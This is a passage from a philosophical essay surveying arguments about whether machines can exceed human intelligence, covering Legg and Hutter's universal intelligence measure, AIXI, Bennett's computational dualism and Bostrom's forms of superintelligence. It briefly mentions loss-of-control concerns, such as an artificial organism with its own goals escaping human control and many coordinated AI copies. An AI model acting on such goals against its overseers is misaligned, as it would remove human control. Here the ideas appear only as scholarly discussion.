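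The argument gives a good reason to expect that copying a brain would take a lot of computing and energy, but it is less clear that every chemical detail matters to thought. Brains keep working while their molecules are constantly being replaced, and in an earlier review, which Cao quotes, Chirimuuta herself compared the lasting patterns in a nervous system to the spiral of a storm. If some of those patterns are what matters to thought, a description of them could be much shorter than a list of molecules. Chirimuuta mentions a very simplified model of part of the visual cortex that performed surprisingly well against a detailed one, and calls the question open. She also says that nobody has yet estimated how much computing a realistic simulation of a neural circuit would need. Without that estimate, we can't tell whether the limit is next decade's electricity supply or the energy of the sun.

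Her conclusion is also narrower than it may seem. She allows that artificial networks may already have "an alien form of information processing" that people could reasonably call intelligence. Such an intelligence could be a superintelligence.

### Intelligence as the ability to survive

*What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (Bruiger, 2021) defines intelligence biologically, as the ability to survive. Organisms maintain and rebuild themselves, and depend on an environment that can kill them, so things matter to them in a way they don't to a program. Bruiger argues that unless an AI is an artificial organism, the intelligence it displays belongs to the people who made or use it.

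Bruiger applies this to a standard comparison between thinking and flight, which suggests that machines might think without neurons, since aeroplanes fly without flapping. Bruiger replies that birds and aeroplanes have more in common than aerodynamics, because in both cases a creature wants to get somewhere: the bird itself, or the aeroplane's passenger.

This is a real difference between organisms and tools, but it does little to limit what tools can do. An aeroplane flies faster than any bird without wanting to reach its destination. The claim that a tool's intelligence belongs to its makers is also hard to apply when the tool outperforms them. Chess programs beat the people who wrote them, so the programmers' skill at chess cannot explain the programs' moves.

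Survival is also a strange measure of intelligence. Bruiger accepts that every living species is intelligent enough for its niche, and that organisms succeed by continuing to live. By that standard bacteria are very successful, and it is unclear why anyone would rank people above them. Someone who adopts the definition can deny that a machine is intelligent, but will need another word for the ability it uses to cure a disease. The definition also doesn't rule out artificial organisms. Bruiger thinks it may not be feasible to build one, and warns that if people did, it would have its own goals and they might lose control of it.

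### Landgrebe and Smith's case for impossibility

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make the strongest claim. In the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), they argue that an AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. In their view, human intelligence is a capability of the brain and central nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system, and nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that would let them operate inside a computer.

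Most physicalists would accept the first premise. The second is ambiguous. It is very plausible if it means that no computer could predict exactly what a particular brain will do, because small differences can grow quickly in complex systems. That is why forecasters cannot say whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year. The premise could also mean that no computer could model a brain well enough to be useful. The weather does not support that claim, because forecasters predict tomorrow's rain without tracking every molecule of air. Searle, who denies that any program is a mind, thought it obvious that a computer could simulate the brain the way computers simulate weather.

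Smith has also described the barrier in weaker terms. When the first edition appeared, he said that overcoming it would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus, according to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022). That is a reason to expect a long wait, but it does not prove that the barrier is impossible to overcome, since new mathematics might do so.

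Even on the strong reading of the second premise, the conclusion does not follow without a third premise, that a machine can match human intelligence only by modelling the human brain. Machines already match people at many tasks without modelling the brain. Calculators add, and chess programs search through positions in a way no grandmaster could.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that chess and arithmetic are simple, closed systems, whereas a conversation is a complex system that changes as it goes along. A machine would indeed fail if it had to predict a speaker's exact words. But to converse well, it only has to say something sensible, and there are usually many sensible things to say. Language models learned to do this from text, without equations for the brain, and well enough to pass a Turing test. If the argument were sound, conversation should have been among the hardest abilities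 for machines to acquire.

There may still be abilities that machines cannot acquire without copying brains. To show that there are, Landgrebe and Smith would have to name one and explain why every other way of achieving it must fail. A general fact about complex systems is not enough, because it concerns how people produce a result and does not rule out other ways of producing it.

### What each view implies for machines above human level

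If Chalmers or Piccinini is right about implementation, a digital computer can have any computational structure that fits in its memory, and it can have more parts than a brain. Neither account sets a maximum on intelligence, so whether such a machine could be more intelligent than people depends on whether a program exists that would make it so.

If tasks constrain structure, as Polger and Shapiro and Cao suggest, a machine that sees as well as a person should resemble the human visual system in some respects, and a machine organised very differently should have different strengths. It might be far better than any person at proofs and unlike a person in almost every other way. That would be a problem for someone who wanted to move a human mind into a computer, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not require a machine to resemble a person.

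If Chirimuuta is right, the main questions are how large and expensive the machine would have to be. A machine that had to simulate the chemistry of neurons might never reach human-level intelligence, let alone surpass it. One that used other methods would still have to be affordable, but it could use more power than the brain's 17 watts.

Even if only living tissue can be intelligent, as the biological views hold, superintelligence would still be possible if people could grow better tissue. Bostrom's definition allows for this, and Chirimuuta thinks synthetic biology is the only feasible route to a human-like AGI, though an unrealistic one at present. The birth canal would not limit the size of a brain grown in a laboratory. Landgrebe and Smith's argument would not apply to such a brain, since nobody would be trying to run it inside a computer.

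Dependence on a material can also favour machines. Chirimuuta notes that today's largest AI models can feasibly run only on specialised chips, and that quantum computers should be able to do things that no classical machine could do in a reasonable time. Nerve cells are too slow to search millions of chess positions a second, however they are arranged, so some kinds of problem solving may be feasible in silicon but not in nerve cells.

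## Formal definitions of intelligence and what they say about hardware

It is difficult to tell whether a material limits intelligence without an exact definition of intelligence, and some computer scientists have tried to provide a mathematical one. The best-known definition places no condition on how a system works inside. Negarestani blames this kind of omission for talk of unbounded intelligence, but intelligence has a maximum under this definition. Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University has tried to determine whether hardware affects that maximum, using a rival theory.

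### A score for every possible agent

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses its next action based on what has happened so far, such as a program or a person pressing keys. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess. Every agent has the same goal of collecting reward, but since an environment can reward anything, the framework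 covers almost any game, problem or test.

An agent's success in an environment is its expected total reward there. Measuring this requires a way to compare early rewards with late ones. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another averages 0.2 over eighty rounds of exploration and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a deadline by admitting only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so how much speed matters depends on the environment.

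The "wide range" consists of every environment a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have equal weight in an average. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although more complicated formulas also fit.

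To measure simplicity, they choose a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written for any other computer, and call it the reference machine. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment μ, the length in bits of its shortest program on that machine. The weight of the environment is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves it. If V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, the agent's universal intelligence is

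Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments.

The formula is easier to follow with only three environments. Suppose an agent has two buttons, left and right, and presses twice. Each correct press earns a reward of 1/2, and the agent sees whether the first press was correct before making the second. The correct presses are left then left in an environment called Left, right then right in Right, and right then left in Switch. If the shortest programs for these environments are 1, 2 and 3 bits long (real ones would be far longer), the environments have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

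| Agent | Reward in Left | Reward in Right | Reward in Switch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.5625 |
| Always presses right | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.3125 |
| Starts left, changes button if it earns nothing | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Starts right, changes button if it earns nothing | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5625 |

The agent that presses left first and switches when it earns nothing scores 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 0, which is 0.625. No strategy scores higher. To score 0.875, the sum of the weights, an agent would have to know which environment it was in before pressing anything.

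The full formula produces some reasonable rankings. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A program that merely remembers which actions have led to rewards ranks above Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because human brains are specialised for human senses. A machine could therefore beat humans on this measure without being a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, since his definition concerns the fields people care about.

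The choice of weights is debatable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Anyone who drops Occam's razor still needs other weights.

The score is also impossible to calculate exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that a computer can only approach it in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build. Legg and Hutter suggested running an agent in a large random sample of environments. An earlier and narrower test, the C-Test, replaces K with a measure that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. The test asks people or machines to continue letter sequences. For example, the sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9 on the test's scale.

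### No condition on structure or speed

Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent "looks intelligent on the inside". They apply this even to Block's lookup table, a gigantic table of stored answers. If it could succeed in a huge range of environments, they would accept its high score.

They also leave out efficiency. They argue that if every real agent unavoidably faces limited resources, a definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Nor would anyone call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a person because its brain was smaller. Fox's conjecture that intelligence requires answering within a time limit partly conflicts with leaving out efficiency. An environment can penalise an agent for taking many turns to learn, but the formula does not account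 for how much computing the agent does between turns.

So the definition is purely behavioural, but scores are still bounded, because no agent can get a reward of more than 1 in any environment and the weights add up to at most 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a slightly different version in which every score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because one environment gives the full reward whatever the agent does and another never gives any.

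One particular agent gets the highest score, and relabelling the scale could not put any other agent above it. This is a stronger reason to think intelligence is limited than a scale that stops at 1, which would not show a limit by itself. Replacing every number n with n/(n + 1) would fit even an endless quantity into such a scale.

### How AIXI chooses an action

That agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. It works as follows:

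1. It considers every computable environment and gives each a starting probability in proportion to 2^(−K).
2. After each observation and reward, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted them well and lowers the rest.
3. For each action it could take next, it works out every way the future might go, assuming that it will keep choosing well, and averages the total reward over all the environments.
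4. It takes the action with the highest average and returns to the second step.

With the two buttons, AIXI would start with probabilities of 4/7 for Left, 2/7 for Right and 1/7 for Switch. The best strategy that starts left scores 0.625 and the best that starts right scores 0.5625, so AIXI presses left. If it earns nothing, it can rule out Left. Right is then twice as likely as Switch, so it presses right. AIXI is therefore the third agent in the table.

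The first press earns reward and reveals something about the environment. AIXI needs no separate mechanism for exploring, because the third step already counts the extra reward that information will bring later. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI stops exploring once it expects to learn nothing useful.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. Some short programs run forever, and there is no general way to tell which ones. Even if K were known, considering every possible future would take far too much computation.

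Computable agents can nevertheless get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Leike and Hutter prove this with a lookup table. An agent could store what AIXI would do in every situation that might arise in, say, the first million steps, and act arbitrarily afterwards. In their version of the measure, later rewards count for less and less, so an agent with a long enough table scores almost as high as AIXI. Each table exists mathematically, but no single method could fill in such tables for every length. Since no computable agent matches AIXI's score, every computable agent is outscored by another, even though all their scores stay below a fixed ceiling. On this measure, it could be true both that machines can always be more intelligent and that intelligence has a limit.

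AIXI also won't necessarily beat more specialised systems at a given task. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start with no knowledge of roads, whereas Google's car system had plenty. Genewein and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair because AIXI is a method of learning, so a trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. Even then, a specialised system may do better on a particular set of tests, because AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only as the range of tests becomes very broad.

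They use AIXI as the end point of a continuum that runs from human-level AGI through superintelligence, and they expect real systems to approach it only from below. This gives superintelligence a precise upper limit, including on how quickly any system can learn from data. But the limit may be very far away. Nobody knows what a person would score, so the gap between people and AIXI is unknown. Brute-force approximations of AIXI also need rapidly growing amounts of computing for steady improvements in score, so practical machines might stall well short of it. This unreachable limit rules out unbounded intelligence on this scale but leaves almost everything else about superintelligence undecided.

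### What the reference machine changes

The formula depends on a choice of reference machine, and there are infinitely many candidates. For some purposes the choice hardly matters. Any universal machine can run programs written for another using an interpreter, which is a program of fixed length, so changing machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. For a system that only predicts a sequence, this adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, however long the sequence.

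Legg and Hutter had warned that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple. The two-button game shows how the ranking could change. On another reference machine, the shortest programs for Left, Right and Switch might be 3, 1 and 2 bits long. The agent that starts left and learns from failure, which had the top score before, now gets 0.375, while the agent that always presses right and never learns gets 0.625.

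An agent that only watches will eventually see enough to correct a bad starting assumption, but AIXI's actions determine what it sees. Leike and Hutter exploit this with what they call a dogmatic prior. They pick any computable pattern of behaviour, such as doing nothing, and construct a reference machine that gives one environment a very high starting probability. That environment is normal as long as the agent follows the pattern, but after the first departure the agent never receives any reward again. AIXI therefore follows the pattern unless it expects very little reward already. While it does so, everything it sees is consistent with both the threat and the ordinary world, so the threat never becomes less likely.

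This can make AIXI perform worse than chance. Suppose the pattern is a way of predicting bits that gets only every third one right. A dogmatic AIXI that plans far ahead would stick to it and earn a third of the possible reward, while an agent tossing a coin would earn half.

Leike and Hutter show that, on a suitable reference machine, AIXI scores almost 0 while some other agent scores almost 1. On another machine, doing nothing is nearly the most intelligent policy. They conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory" of intelligence.

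Leike and Hutter agree that their reference machines are unnatural, but a ban on contrived machines would need a satisfactory definition of a natural one, and nobody has found one. Requiring a short interpreter between the chosen machine and some standard one could still allow rigged machines. Suppose a machine is rigged so that AIXI obeys a dogmatic pattern whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward. That machine needs only 10 extra bits to run any program written for the original. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe the pattern, but it can also be short, because a pattern such as doing nothing has a short description. Someone would also still have to choose the standard machine.

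### Why no agent is better at everything

Pareto optimality avoids the problem because it compares policies without weighting the environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal when the environments include all computable ones. Hutter's 2002 proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal had seemed to count in AIXI's favour whatever the reference machine, but the later result means that it does not distinguish AIXI from other policies in that setting.

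The two-button game shows why. With only three environments, the agent that always presses right is not Pareto optimal, because the agent that starts right but learns from failure does better in Left and equally well in the others. If we add a fourth environment, where the first press is never rewarded and the second is rewarded only if it is right, the agent that always presses right gets 1/2 there and the learner gets nothing. For any policy, however bad, we can add an environment that rewards it and penalizes its rivals.

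Legg and Hutter had given a more vivid case. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. The player keeps the note after a yes and loses it after a no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player has noticed the pattern and says yes, and the man then shoots them. Someone too dim to notice it might say no and survive.

Machine A beat a person on every score in the earlier table of proofs, planning, recall and conversation, which was possible because the table listed only four abilities. If the list included all computable environments, no superintelligence could beat a person, or even a rock, in every one. Anyone who claims that a machine far exceeds humans therefore has to choose a narrower list or, as with Machine B, choose weights. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the score to tasks of current and future human interest, though this would lose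 many of AIXI's mathematical guarantees.

For any choice of reference machine, some agent has the highest score, but the ranking of agents, including which one comes first, depends on that choice.

### Bennett's case against software minds

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, sees the result about reference machines as a sign of a deeper mistake, which he calls computational dualism. Descartes thought an immaterial mind controlled the body through the pineal gland. Bennett thinks AI researchers have replaced mind and body with software and hardware, and treat software as a mind that could be intelligent by itself.

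Bennett objects that software has no behaviour until something interprets it. He writes the software as f1, the interpreter as f2 and the surrounding world, including the machine's body, as f3. What happens in the world is f3(f2(f1)). Suppose a program consists of the single instruction 1, which turns one robot's wheels forwards and another's backwards. It makes no sense to ask whether the program by itself is good at reaching a door. Bennett concludes that claims about how well a software superintelligence would perform are subjective unless they include the interpreter.

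A physicalist should accept the point about software, since a program is a way of arranging hardware. Genewein and colleagues can accept it too, because substrate independence requires only that a different computer can reproduce the program's behaviour, using an interpreter if necessary.

The connection with Leike and Hutter's result is weaker. In the Legg-Hutter formula, an agent is a rule that states which action follows each history, so its behaviour is fixed without any interpretation. The reference machine is used to measure how simple each environment is, not to run the agent. That measure determines the weights in the score and AIXI's expectations about the world. Leike and Hutter trace the trouble to a lack of exploration, which leaves AIXI stuck with its initial assumptions. A living creature with equally dogmatic assumptions would have the same problem. Bennett admits that his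 three functions are an informal analogy, and his theory does not depend on it.

### A switch and a lamp

Bennett wants to describe a mind as part of the world. He starts with the possible states of the environment. Four states are enough to show how the theory works:

| State | Switch | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | on |
| 2 | up | off |
| 3 | down | on |
| 4 | down | off |

A fact is a set of states, and it is true whenever the environment is in one of them. "The switch is up" is the set of states 1 and 2. "The lamp matches the switch", meaning it is on when the switch is up and off when the switch is down, is the set of states 1 and 4. Four states give 16 such sets.

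A real device can register or act on only some of these. The ones it can use make up what Bennett calls its vocabulary, which is how hardware enters the theory. Suppose a device's vocabulary is "up", "down", "match" and "mismatch". A statement is one or more terms that could all be true at once. This device has eight statements: the four single terms and the pairs "up and match", "up and mismatch", "down and match" and "down and mismatch".

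A task consists of inputs and their correct outputs, where an output completes an input by adding to it. Here the task is to make the lamp match the switch. The inputs are "up" and "down", and the correct outputs are "up and match" and "down and match". A policy is a statement that restricts which outputs the device may give, and it is correct if it allows the correct outputs and no others.

To learn, the device has to find a policy from only part of the task. Suppose it has seen one example, with the input "up" and the correct output "up and match". Two policies fit, "match" and "up and match". Bennett's rule is to choose the weakest policy, meaning the one contained in the most statements. Three statements contain "match" (itself and two of the pairs), while only one contains "up and match". The device therefore chooses "match", which also gives the right answer when the switch goes down.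 The stronger policy allows no output in that case.

Choosing the weakest policy differs from choosing the simplest, because weakness depends on what a policy permits rather than on the length of its description. That length varies with the language, which is the problem reference machines cause. Bennett had argued in earlier work that if every task is equally likely, learning by choosing the weakest policy takes no more examples than learning by any other rule.

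A device whose vocabulary is "up", "down", "on" and "off" fails the same problem. After the example "up and on", its weakest correct policy is "on", so it wrongly leaves the lamp on when the switch goes down. More examples would not help, because no statement in this vocabulary allows both "up and on" and "down and off" while excluding the other two pairs. The device follows the same learning rule, so the failure comes from its body, which cannot represent the relation it needs to learn.

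### Bennett's upper bound

According to Proposition 1 in Bennett's paper, the most intelligent option for any task is to take the vocabulary with the highest utility and the weakest correct policy within it. Utility is the difference in weakness between a task's weakest and strongest correct policies, so it measures how much room a vocabulary leaves for general policies. Utility is highest when the vocabulary contains every set of states.

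In the example, both devices have a utility of 2 after seeing one case, because the weakest policy has a weakness of 3 and the strongest has a weakness of 1. Yet only one device can do the full task. Utility on the cases seen so far is therefore a poor guide to which hardware will handle new ones.

The complete vocabulary also becomes enormous as states are added. With four states, it has 16 terms and 941 statements, compared with eight statements for each of the small devices. With ten, it would have 1,024 terms and more than 10^154 statements. Bennett accepts that no real system could reach the bound, because real systems have finite vocabularies and large vocabularies may make tasks intractable.

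Bennett presents the bound as objective because it does not depend on a reference machine. But it does depend on treating every task as equally likely, which he defends by arguing that nothing in the environment favours one goal over another. Equal weighting is still an assumption, and it applies to the tasks that a particular vocabulary can express. A device with "match" in its vocabulary has a different list of tasks from one without it. The actual world also presents some tasks far more often than others, and a learner biased towards those would do better in it. Bennett has replaced the choice of a reference machine with a different assumption, which may be better but is not obviously neutral.

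### Whether AGI will be "safer, but more limited"

Bennett concludes that AGI will be "safer, but more limited" than people have theorised. The "more limited" part is true if people theorised that someone could build AIXI, because no finite device has the complete vocabulary, and some relations in the world will be beyond any particular device, as matching was for the one with "on" and "off". Hutter and Legg, whom Bennett criticises, also say that nobody can build AIXI, so they agree with him on this point.

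That doesn't mean machines will be limited to anything near human level, because people have finite vocabularies too. Human eyes can't detect ultraviolet light, and nobody can keep a thousand numbers in mind at once. Bennett's theory doesn't include an estimate of how large a human vocabulary is or how large a machine's could be. Engineers can also add to a machine's vocabulary by giving it new sensors or more memory. Adding one detector for "match" would let the second device do its task.

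Hardware dependence therefore lowers the limit on each machine's intelligence, but that limit depends on the machine's body, so better hardware can raise it. To establish a limit on all machines, someone would have to show how many distinctions a physical system can make and use, which is a question for physics and engineering. The proposition shows only that every such system falls short of an ideal that humans also fall short of.

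The claim about safety has even less support. Bennett says existing research on AGI risk assumes computational dualism, but Carlsmith's argument, for example, depends on what a system can do, and works equally well if the system is a computer, its sensors and its surroundings taken together. A machine can be far below the theoretical maximum and still be dangerous. The proposition also doesn't cover which goals a machine would have or whether people could stop it.

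### Agents that belong to the world they predict

Another defect of AIXI, which Bennett's theory is meant to avoid, is that it models itself as separate from its environment. Its hypotheses cover only computable environments, but AIXI is incomputable, so none of them can describe an environment that contains AIXI itself. Nor can any describe an environment that contains a second AIXI, so the first one's predictions there might never become accurate.

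*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) removes the separation between agent and environment. Its agents form beliefs about "universes", each of which includes the agent and everything around it. They predict their own actions as well as their observations. Current language-model agents do something similar, since a single network often predicts a sequence that contains both.

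For this to work, the agent's list of possible universes has to include the real one, which may contain other agents that are predicting that agent. Adding the missing agents to the list fails because when one agent expands its list to include another, its beliefs and therefore its behaviour change, so the other agent's list no longer describes it correctly. They need a list that already contains every agent who reasons from it.

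Meulemans and colleagues use an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions ordinary programs cannot. It answers questions about what a universal predictor predicts, including in universes whose inhabitants consult the oracle. This self-reference could create a paradox, but earlier researchers had shown how to avoid one for a similar device, called a reflective oracle. Imagine a program that asks the oracle whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite. Either definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers at random, with equal chances, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and there is no contradiction. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent version of their own oracle also exists, and that the resulting predictions become accurate over time in every universe on the list.

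Embedded agents can behave differently from AIXI. Suppose two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In standard game theory, the rational choice is to betray. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about what its copy will choose, so it may cooperate. Occam's razor favors universes that contain similar agents. If two agents each need a program of 1,000 bits, describing them separately takes 2,000 bits, but describing one and adding "and a copy of it" takes little more than 1,000, so universes with similar agents start with a higher probability. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should treat its choice as evidence in this way, and Meulemans and colleagues adopt the approach partly because it makes cooperation possible.

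The extension lets AIXI reason about agents like itself, but the starting probabilities still depend on the choice of a universal Turing machine. Dogmatic beliefs also remain a danger, and Meulemans and colleagues warn that they could become worse, because an agent's beliefs about itself now affect its beliefs about everything else.

Their agents are also embedded in a more limited sense than Bennett's devices. They account for being part of the world and for the possibility that others are predicting them, but they can use memory and energy freely and never wear out. Bennett's devices have bodies that restrict what they can represent, although he doesn't say how much any real body could represent.

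## The case that machines can exceed human intelligence

Nobody has calculated how intelligent a physical system could be, but people can argue that the maximum is above human level without knowing where it is. The usual argument has three premises:

1. Physical processes produced human intelligence.
2. Nothing suggests that evolution stopped at the most intelligent system that physics allows.
3. Many of the limits on human brains come from biology and do not apply to machines.

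Physicalists accept the first premise, and the other two depend on evidence about brains and computers. Even if all three are true, the conclusion that machines can be more intelligent than people is only probable. Extra speed or memory helps only if the machine is organised to use it, and someone has to work out how to organise it that way.

### Chalmers's steps from AI to AI++

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. He argues that people will build AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, unless something such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop prevents it. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that Chalmers, in a talk, had refused to define any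 of these terms. The published paper defines them by comparison with people, which is enough to make sense of AI+ even without a theory of intelligence.

Chalmers has two arguments that human-level AI is possible. One is that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. Some critics deny that the brain is a computer. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, thinks it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build a machine that uses the same processes, because the argument doesn't require an ordinary computer. Chirimuuta's point about the resources needed to simulate neurons is harder to answer, since it concerns what is feasible in practice.

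The other argument avoids that problem. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster and without copying the brain. Chalmers admits that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat. Evolution's success on Earth is weak evidence against this, because people could only find themselves on a planet where it had succeeded.

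Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ relies on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programmers can usually improve a program, and Chalmers expects that learning algorithms can be improved too. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a person is still only as intelligent as that person.

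The computer scientist Walsh (2016) disputes this last step in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Walsh points out that learning algorithms often reach a limit on a task that no amount of tuning can raise, and that people had improved the algorithms only slowly and with difficulty. Individual methods level off, but the field as a whole has kept improving. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year for a decade, mostly through many small changes.

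The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on machines designing better machines, so it depends on whether these improvements would continue or die out. Superintelligence could still be possible if this process failed, because people might build it by other means.

### What holds the brain back

Carlsmith lists the brain's main constraints as cell count, energy, communication speed, signalling frequency, memory, the reliability of its parts, and how fast information can get in and out. The brain's roughly 100 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion connections have to fit inside a skull, while supercomputers can be the size of warehouses. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, whereas a chip can go through about two billion cycles in that time.

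That is a ratio of roughly ten million, but it does not mean a computer could think ten million times as fast as a person, because a neuron does much more each time it fires than a transistor does in one cycle. The slow rate of neurons matters most for tasks that can't be divided up. Bostrom notes in *Superintelligence* (2014), excerpted by AI Impacts as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, that anything the brain does in under a second can involve only about a hundred steps in a row. The brain makes up for this by doing many things in parallel, which works well for recognising a face but badly for a long calculation where each step depends on the last.

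Slow signals also limit the size of a brain. Suppose that any two parts of a system must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within ten milliseconds, which leaves five for each direction. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, so they cover at most 60 centimetres in five milliseconds, and a wider brain would be too slow. Light covers 1,500 kilometres in that time, so a machine that used light could be the size of a dwarf planet and still meet the requirement, if anyone could build and power it.

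These figures support the claim that evolution didn't reach the maximum possible intelligence. Larger brains need more food, more cooling and more time to develop, and they have to fit inside a skull. These constraints may explain why human brains stopped growing, but they have no obvious connection to how intelligent a physical system could be.

They are weaker evidence that a machine without those constraints would be more intelligent. Sperm whales have brains about five times the size of ours, but nobody thinks they are five times as intelligent. Engineers can measure speed and size without a theory of intelligence, but they need another reason to expect a faster or larger machine to think better. The best reason so far is experience. Carlsmith cites machines that had already matched or beaten people at calculation, games and image recognition, as well as the variation in ability among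 people and between species.

### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. One is speed superintelligence, which can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to the EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*. If it ran a thousand times as fast as a person, it would finish a year's thinking in less than nine hours. We could test for this form by timing a system against people, without a theory of intelligence.

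Walsh objects that speed alone doesn't bring intelligence, because a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Chalmers likewise doesn't count a machine as more intelligent just because it is faster. But Bostrom's definition is about speeding up a human mind, which can already play chess. Such a mind, if it ran fast enough, could do a person's lifetime of work in a month. Its advantage would be smaller in a field like medicine, where it would still have to wait years for the results of a trial.

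EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. This definition is broader than Bostrom's 1998 definition, which excluded groups. Existing companies still don't qualify, because a collective would have to vastly outperform them. To judge whether it does, we need a list of domains and a way to rank performance in each, but again we don't need a theory of what intelligence is. How much the extra intellects help depends on the task. A million chemists could test a million compounds at once, but a million mathematicians couldn't speed up a proof very much if every step depended on the last.

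The third form, defined in EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, is at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". A theory would be most useful here. Without one, researchers could still test whether a machine solves problems that people fail to solve, however many people try and however long they take. Success would be good evidence of higher quality, though people might have failed for another reason, such as never trying the right approach. But a list of solved problems would not show what made the machine better or how much further the improvement could go. It is reasonable for Negarestani to demand an account of structure from anyone who makes claims about those questions.

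### Six advantages of digital systems

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems over biological ones. All six increase as computers improve, and people can check each one without a theory of intelligence.

| Advantage | What it means | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Current language models can take in several books in seconds | Count the words per second |
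| Internal processing speed | More computing allows faster steps, or more of them at once | Time the same task on different hardware |
| Working memory and memorisation | A machine can keep far more in mind than a person and memorise much of the internet | Test recall |
| Substrate independence | The same system can move to a better computer | Compare its outputs on both computers |
| Lossless replication | A copy includes everything the original has learned | Compare the files |
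| Sharing of experience | Many copies can learn from what happens to one | Test one copy on what another has learned |

Bostrom adds that a billion copies of a program could update one another every hour with whatever each had learned. He argues that copies with the same goal would avoid many of the conflicts that make human organisations inefficient. Engineers could also change one part of a program and test the result, which would be difficult and dangerous to do with a living brain.

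Copying is a route above human level that doesn't depend on better ideas about thinking. If people ever build one machine as capable as a good scientist, they can run as many copies as they have computers for. They might not be able to afford many at first, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years. However, the copies would tend to have the same blind spots, and a thousand copies of a mediocre mathematician might never find a proof that one brilliant mathematician would.

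Digital systems have drawbacks too. Analogue machines could in principle use less energy. Genewein and colleagues also discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, general ideas partly because they can communicate so little at a time. Someone who can speak only a few words a second has to work out what matters, while a machine that can send and receive everything might never need to, and so might never learn to form such ideas. Removing one of the brain's limits could therefore sometimes make a system worse. Models trained on human writing do seem to pick up human concepts, though it isn't clear whether that fully solves the problem.

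### Whether people can already understand everything

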